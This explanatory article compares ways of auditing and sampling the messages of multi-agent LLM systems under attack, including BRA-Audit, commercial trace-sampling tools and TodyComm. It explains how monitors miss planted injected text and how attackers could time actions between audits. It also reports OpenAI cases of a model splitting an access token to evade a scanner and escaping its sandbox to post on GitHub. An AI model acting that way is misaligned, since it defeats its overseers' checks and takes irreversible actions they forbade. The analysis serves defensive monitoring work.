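| Output audited | Weight cleared from each later output | Later outputs | Exposure removed |
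|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Second | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Third | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Fourth | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The scheduler picks the second output. If it has another check left, it recalculates. Auditing the first output now removes only 4 instead of 12, because auditing the second already protects the third and fourth.

The gap since an agent's last audit can change which output the scheduler picks. If nobody has audited the third output's agent for five rounds, that output's weight rises from 2 to 10. Auditing it then removes 4 + 3 + 10 = 17, so the scheduler picks the third output over the second.

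The last output always scores zero because nothing comes after it, but it is the one the user receives. BRA-Audit therefore requires the auditor to check the final answer, and this check counts towards the budget. With four candidates and a ratio of 0.4, the budget is one check, which goes to the final answer in the last round.

If an audit finds a problem, the system stops the affected outputs from spreading, undoes and reruns the work in the region the auditor has just read, and repeats the audit. If the audit of the second output in the chain fails, the agents redo at most two outputs. An auditor that waited until the end would have to read all four outputs, and the agents might have to redo them all.

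### Results under attack

Wang and colleagues first tested the method on AgentsNet, a benchmark in which agents form a network and solve problems together, such as agreeing on a value or electing a leader. They told a fifth of the agents to insert false claims, misleading evidence or corrupted results. Most tests used the open model Qwen3-235B.

| Arrangement | How it checks | Score | Tokens, in thousands |
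|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no guard | does not check | 0.816 | 26.7 |
| Attack, no guard | does not check | 0.441 | 39.5 |
| GuardAgent | turns safety requirements into code | 0.574 | 42.8 |
| AuditAgent | audits round by round | 0.714 | 48.4 |
| TrinityGuard | uses monitors assigned in advance | 0.763 | 55.0 |
| BRA-Audit | audits selected points | 0.821 | 54.5 |
| PeerGuard | agents inspect each other in every round | 0.836 | 65.8 |
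| Multi-Agent Debate | agents repeatedly question each other's answers | 0.866 | 76.1 |

BRA-Audit used 17% fewer tokens than PeerGuard and 28% fewer than debate, counting the agents' own work. Compared with the attacked system without a guard, BRA-Audit added 15,000 tokens, about 43% fewer than the 26,300 PeerGuard added. BRA-Audit scored 0.015 lower than PeerGuard, a difference of about the size that could come from repeating the experiment.

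Debate scored higher than the system did when it wasn't under attack. Part of debate's score must therefore come from correcting the agents' ordinary mistakes, which an operator might also want.

The attack did the most damage where all the agents had to agree. On the consensus task, the score fell from 0.963 to 0.074, and BRA-Audit brought it back to 0.963. On leader election, BRA-Audit raised the score from 0.148 to 0.519, still below the 0.593 reached without an attack.

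BRA-Audit's overhead grew faster than the number of agents. It was 4,800 tokens with four agents, 8,500 with eight and 31,800 with sixteen, partly because messages travelled along longer paths and the auditor had more to read at each point. Overall token use was lowest in networks where a few agents had most of the connections. An audit at such a hub shortens many later audits, which should benefit systems with an orchestrator.

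### How much the placement adds

The researchers also varied the audit ratio on two other tasks. One used 150 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning problems. In the other, called Research, agents developed research ideas together and were scored on innovation, safety and feasibility. At a ratio of 0.4, the researchers also tried choosing the audit points at random.

| Share audited | BBH accuracy | BBH tokens | Research score | Research tokens | False alarms on harmless BBH / Research runs |
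|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.0% | 6,900 | 0.757 | 33,200 | 0% / 0% |
| 40%, random | 82.0% | 8,010 | 0.821 | 37,400 | – |
| 40%, BRA-Audit | 86.0% | 8,180 | 0.902 | 38,500 | 4.7% / 6.0% |
| 60% | 87.3% | 9,570 | 0.906 | 42,900 | – |
| 100% | 89.3% | 11,310 | 0.897 | 46,800 | 12.0% / 16.0% |

Without a guard, the attack reduced BBH accuracy from 92.0% to 39.3% and the Research score from 0.897 to 0.377. Random placement recovered 42.7 points on BBH, about 91% of the 46.7 points that BRA-Audit recovered. On Research, it recovered about 85% as much as BRA-Audit. Random placement also did better at a ratio of 0.4 than BRA-Audit did at 0.2, so in these tests the number of checks mattered more than their exact position.

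The difference on BBH is only six questions out of 150. The Research result is more convincing because BRA-Audit restored the score to its level before the attack and random placement did not. If random placement could skip the final answer, part of BRA-Audit's lead may come from its rule about auditing the final answer rather than from the weights.

On AgentsNet, removing only the reach from the weight lowered the score from 0.821 to 0.793, while removing only the gap lowered it to 0.758. The gap makes the auditor rotate among the agents, which seems to matter more than how much later work depends on an output. Simply auditing each agent in turn might give much of the same benefit, and an operator could do that without a graph.

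The false alarm figures are a good argument for limiting checks. When the auditor read everything, it raised false alarms on 18 of 150 harmless BBH runs (12%). If each audit raised false alarms independently, auditing 40% of the points would produce them on about 5% of runs, close to the observed 4.7%. The scheduler seems to reduce false alarms simply by making fewer checks.

Fewer audits can also mean more repeated work. On Research, raising the ratio from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the tokens used for audits from 2,240 to 11,130 but reduced those used for undoing and repeating work from 13,140 to 5,640. At BRA-Audit's preferred ratio of 0.4, repeated work still used more tokens than the audits. The budget limits the number of auditor calls, but not how much text the auditor reads in each call or how much work a failed audit triggers.

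All the token figures for guards come from attacked runs. Harmless runs would have little work to repeat, but the audits would still use tokens. If they used as many as in the attacked runs, a ratio of 0.4 would add about 39% to the tokens of a harmless BBH run and about 25% to those of a harmless Research run.

### What the weights ignore

The weights depend on who wrote an output, when an auditor last checked that agent, and what comes after, but not on what the output contains or what the receiver can do with it. A note about formatting and a list of email recipients get the same weight if they are in the same position in the graph.

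In the copper task, the agents write seven messages, m2 to m8. If they form a chain and all gaps are 1, auditing each of them removes the following amounts of exposure:

| m2 | m3 | m4 | m5 | m6 | m7 | m8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 65 | 72 | 66 | 50 | 27 | 0 |

With two checks, BRA-Audit must use one on m8, the final report, and it uses the other on m4, which is only a request for the analyst to calculate some price changes. The auditor reads m3 before reaching m4, so it could notice the planted line about the archive address. But m3 accurately reports what a web page contains, and the auditor may accept it. If the orchestrator then copies the address into m6, the next audit comes at m8, after the email has gone. The system can run m5 to m8 again, but that won't take back the email and might send a second one.

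The operator could fix this by making m6 compulsory too. If a third check is available, auditing m3 now removes 39 and auditing m4 removes 36, so the scheduler picks m3. The checks then cover the two messages that a person who understood the task would have chosen. Most of the improvement comes from knowing that m6 leads to an email, which the graph doesn't include.

A missed fault also affects later audits in the same round. When an audit finds nothing wrong, later auditors trust the output it checked and don't read anything before it. If the auditor accepts the archive address at m4, the auditor at m8 may have no record that the address came from a web page. Rereading the whole conversation would preserve that evidence, but auditors would have to read much more text.

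The schedule is also predictable to anyone who knows the graph and the audit history. Hiding an output is still difficult because the auditor reads whole regions, but an attacker could time an irreversible action to happen between audits. Random sampling doesn't have this weakness if the attacker cannot learn which messages the operator will draw.

### What random sampling catches

Suppose the operator checks a random share s of messages, and the check detects a fault with probability d. If a fault shows in k messages and the draws and the check's errors are independent, the chance of catching it at least once is

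1 − (1 − s·d)ᵏ

The next table uses Anthropic's detection rate of 83% for overreaching tool calls.

| Share checked | Fault in 1 message | In 5 messages | In 20 messages | In 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 4% | 15% | 57% |
| 10% | 8% | 35% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 33% | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Checking a tenth of messages will probably catch an analyst that labels monthly changes as weekly in every summary, but it will probably miss a single email to the wrong address. Even the repeated fault is first caught, on average, at about the twelfth faulty message (1/(s·d)). That delay may be acceptable for a mislabelled percentage, but detecting a leak of trading plans is of little use to a firm that has already leaked them eleven times.

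For single faults, sampling doesn't improve the economics of a check. If the operator checks a share s of messages that all look alike, both the average loss prevented and the cost shrink by the same factor, so s cancels out of the break-even rule:

s·p·d·L > s·(c + (1 − p)·f·H)

If a check is worth its cost on one such message, it is worth running on all of them. Sampling makes sense when the operator can't afford or run more checks, or when catching a fault once stops it from happening again. In the second case, the first few checks provide most of the benefit. For a fault that appears in twenty messages, checking 10% of messages instead of none raises the chance of catching it by 82 percentage points, and checking 20% adds only another 15.

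This may explain why random placement did so well against BRA-Audit. The malicious agents had standing instructions to insert false material, so the auditor could catch them at many points. A sampler may have fewer chances to catch ordinary failures. *TRACER* (2026), a method for estimating when a conversation between an agent and a user is at risk of failing, worked best when it used the highest peaks of uncertainty. *TRACER* attributes breakdowns to a few decisive moments, which would make k small.

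The check's errors may not be independent either. If the detector always catches or always misses a given planted line, the chance of catching one that appears in twenty messages is

d·(1 − (1 − s)²⁰) = 0.83 × 0.88 = 73%

and it can never exceed 83%, however many messages contain the line.

An operator can combine compulsory checks with random ones. With two checks per copper summary, it could always check m6 and pick the second at random from the other six messages, so each of those has a one in six chance of being checked each week. If the orchestrator copies too much of the user's request into m2 every week, this plan has about a 77% chance of catching it within ten weeks, while always checking m3 and m6 would never catch it.

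Random checks also help the operator estimate how often faults occur, which is difficult to do from checks of suspicious messages alone. But the estimate is rough unless the sample is large.

### Sampling in commercial tools

Software companies sampled their records long before they used language models. OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for recording what software does. Its *Sampling* documentation says that you don't need every record to get a useful picture of a system in which most requests succeed. A *trace* is a record of all the steps in one request. In an agent system, a trace can contain a whole run, including every message and tool call.

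Tools that evaluate agents take the same approach. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, expects developers to evaluate every trace while building a system, and probably only a small sample once the system has many users. AWS's *Create online evaluation* describes a service that scores agent sessions with language models. The operator can sample between 0.01% and 100% of sessions, and the default is 10%. A firm that sends one copper summary a week and keeps the default would check about five sessions a year.

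Fiddler, another monitoring company, says that a sample of 5 to 20% often works as well as full coverage for tracking trends. It recommends evaluating at least 1,000 traces per monitoring period and advises against sampling rates below about 1%. It also tells customers to evaluate every trace when they use an evaluator as a guardrail. This is sensible because sampling can reveal a trend that appears in many traces but can miss the single event a guardrail often has to stop.

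Fiddler makes one sampling decision for each trace, so it evaluates either all of a run's matching steps or none of them. The sampling formula should therefore count runs instead of messages. At a 10% sampling rate, the chance of catching at least one of twenty faulty messages is about 88% if each is in a separate weekly run, but only about 10% if all twenty are in the same run.

Sampling whole runs lets the checker see how the messages fit together, which matters for harm that no single message contains. An operator with a few very long runs may still prefer to sample stretches within each run, so that no run goes completely unchecked.

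Adding a second evaluator at the same sampling rate doesn't widen coverage. Fiddler chooses traces by a fixed calculation on each trace, so two rules with the same rate evaluate the same traces. If a privacy check and a planted-text check each run at 10%, both cover the same 10% of traces, and the other 90% go unchecked.

Sampling settings can cause mistakes because products use different scales. A rate of 1.0 means every matching trace in Fiddler's programming interface, but 1% of sessions in AWS's starter toolkit. A developer who copies the number from Fiddler to AWS could believe that the system evaluates everything when it skips 99 sessions in 100.

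LangChain lets the operator combine sampling with filters. An evaluator can run only on traces that call a particular tool, that a user complained about, or that received a low score from another evaluator. The copper system's owner could evaluate every run that sends an email and a tenth of the others. LangChain also lets the operator cap an evaluator's weekly spending. An evaluator that reaches its cap pauses until Monday or until someone raises the cap, so runs late in a busy week could go unchecked. Lowering the sampling rate as the money runs out would be safer for a system that can do harm every day.

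### Checking after the fact

These evaluators are passive checks because they read what has already happened. AWS's service has a session idle timeout of 15 minutes by default and one minute at minimum. A check after that delay is suitable for finding recurring faults, but it comes much too late to stop the copper email.

If the operator finds in a sample that the analyst has mislabelled a price change, they can use the stored record to check all the earlier summaries for the same mistake. Fiddler keeps all traces, including those its evaluators skip, but checking the skipped ones requires a new rule with a higher sampling rate, because rerunning the check at the old rate would skip the same traces.

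The operator can also replace random sampling with a quick check of every record. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) compares a compact model that returns short, fixed-format judgements with language models that write out theirs. The compact model found more of the unsafe traces in two test sets, while the language model GLM raised fewer false alarms and gave explanations. The paper suggests using the compact model to choose which traces to examine more closely. This is a cascade applied to finished runs, so the second check doesn't keep anyone waiting.

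Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval similarly used a model to grade the harm in each flagged session from 0 to 10. A fully reversible change to a local file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. Anthropic used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. Grading by severity is a good way to decide what a person should read first. But because the sessions were not a random sample, the results can't show how common harm is in ordinary use.

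People who supervise agents often sample too, though not at random. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers, who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. It also cites three user studies of an interface designed to help people find errors in agents' records. The interface improved people's confidence more than their accuracy, so an operator should test reviewers on records with known faults before relying on them.

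OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that shows the limits of checking single actions. OpenAI staff were using a model built to work for very long periods when a security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner had no complete token to detect. The model wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Someone reading the whole run would have found that explanation, but a random check of one action might have turned up only half a token.

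In another case, the model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. It spent an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment, found one, and posted the results publicly on GitHub as a proposed code change. OpenAI quickly closed the proposal, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. Sampling would probably have missed the post, which was a single irreversible act, but a monitor could have noticed the model's repeated attempts during the hour before it.

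How much those attempts help depends on how suspicious each one looks. Suppose the operator checked a tenth of 60 attempts. If the check recognised 83% of attempts, the operator would almost certainly catch at least one. If each attempt looked nearly normal and the check recognised only 10%, the chance would fall to about 45%.

OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that reads the run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour and that everything they missed was low-severity.

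OpenAI gives no detection or false alarm rates, and it uses the term "low severity" loosely. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI also says it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after the model returned to use. This is weak evidence, because the monitoring might have missed some cases. Even so, reading the whole run while someone can still pause it clearly suits this kind of behaviour better than sampling single actions.

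### Sending fewer messages

The operator can also check a larger share of the messages with a fixed number of checks by limiting how many messages the agents exchange. In *TodyComm*, Fan, Tognoli and colleagues (2026) built a system that decides before each round which agents may write to which. In their main tests, six agents answered the same question over four rounds, and two, three or four of them turned malicious in the third or fourth round.

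Before each round of messages, a small neural network scores each agent from 0 to 1 based on the agent's earlier outputs, the outputs of the agents that wrote to it, and the differences between them. The system leaves out agents with low scores. It multiplies the scores of each remaining pair and adds connections starting with the highest product, skipping any that would create a loop or exceed an agent's limit on messages sent or received. The network learns by trial and error which connections lead to correct final answers, so training requires questions with known answers but not labels that identify the malicious agents.

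The table shows accuracy when four of the six agents turned malicious. In the first column, every agent was connected to every other agent in every round. In the last two columns, each agent could send and receive at most two messages per round and at most one, respectively.

| Benchmark | Complete connections | TodyComm, no limit | Limit of two | Limit of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% | 70.6% |
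| ARC-Challenge | 64.3% | 81.1% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 37.3% | 80.5% | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| MedQA | 41.8% | 57.5% | 58.0% | 56.5% |

Choosing the connections made the biggest difference, and the limits usually added a small further improvement. The limits were less useful with fewer malicious agents. On MMLU with two malicious agents, a limit of two reduced accuracy from 72.1% to 69.9%. A limit of one reduced token use by about a quarter on OpenBookQA but by less than 5% on the other three benchmarks.

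Having fewer messages could matter more to an operator who checks them. Six agents can have at most 15 connections without forming a loop, so they can send at most 45 messages over three rounds of communication. A limit of one reduces this maximum to 15 messages. An operator who can make 15 checks would then cover every message instead of a third of them. Fan and colleagues did not test TodyComm together with a guardrail.

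Judging by the accuracy figures, these agents may not have needed to talk to each other at all. A single ordinary agent scored 70.6% on MMLU, the same as the six-agent system with four malicious agents and a limit of one. Using six agents was still useful as protection, because an operator that relies on one agent may pick a malicious one. But if one agent can answer a question alone, several agents could answer it independently, and the operator would have no messages between them to check.

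The copper task leaves much less room for limits, because the orchestrator needs separate returns from the researcher, the analyst and the mailer to complete it. The operator could still prevent extra exchanges, such as follow-up questions that don't affect the summary, or direct messages between the researcher and the mailer.

TodyComm also reacts one round late. It chooses the connections for each round based on what the agents wrote in earlier rounds, so an agent that has behaved well can send its first malicious message before its score falls. The system can cut that agent off in the next round or ignore its final answer, but if the first message contains the wrong address for an email, the mailer may already have sent it.
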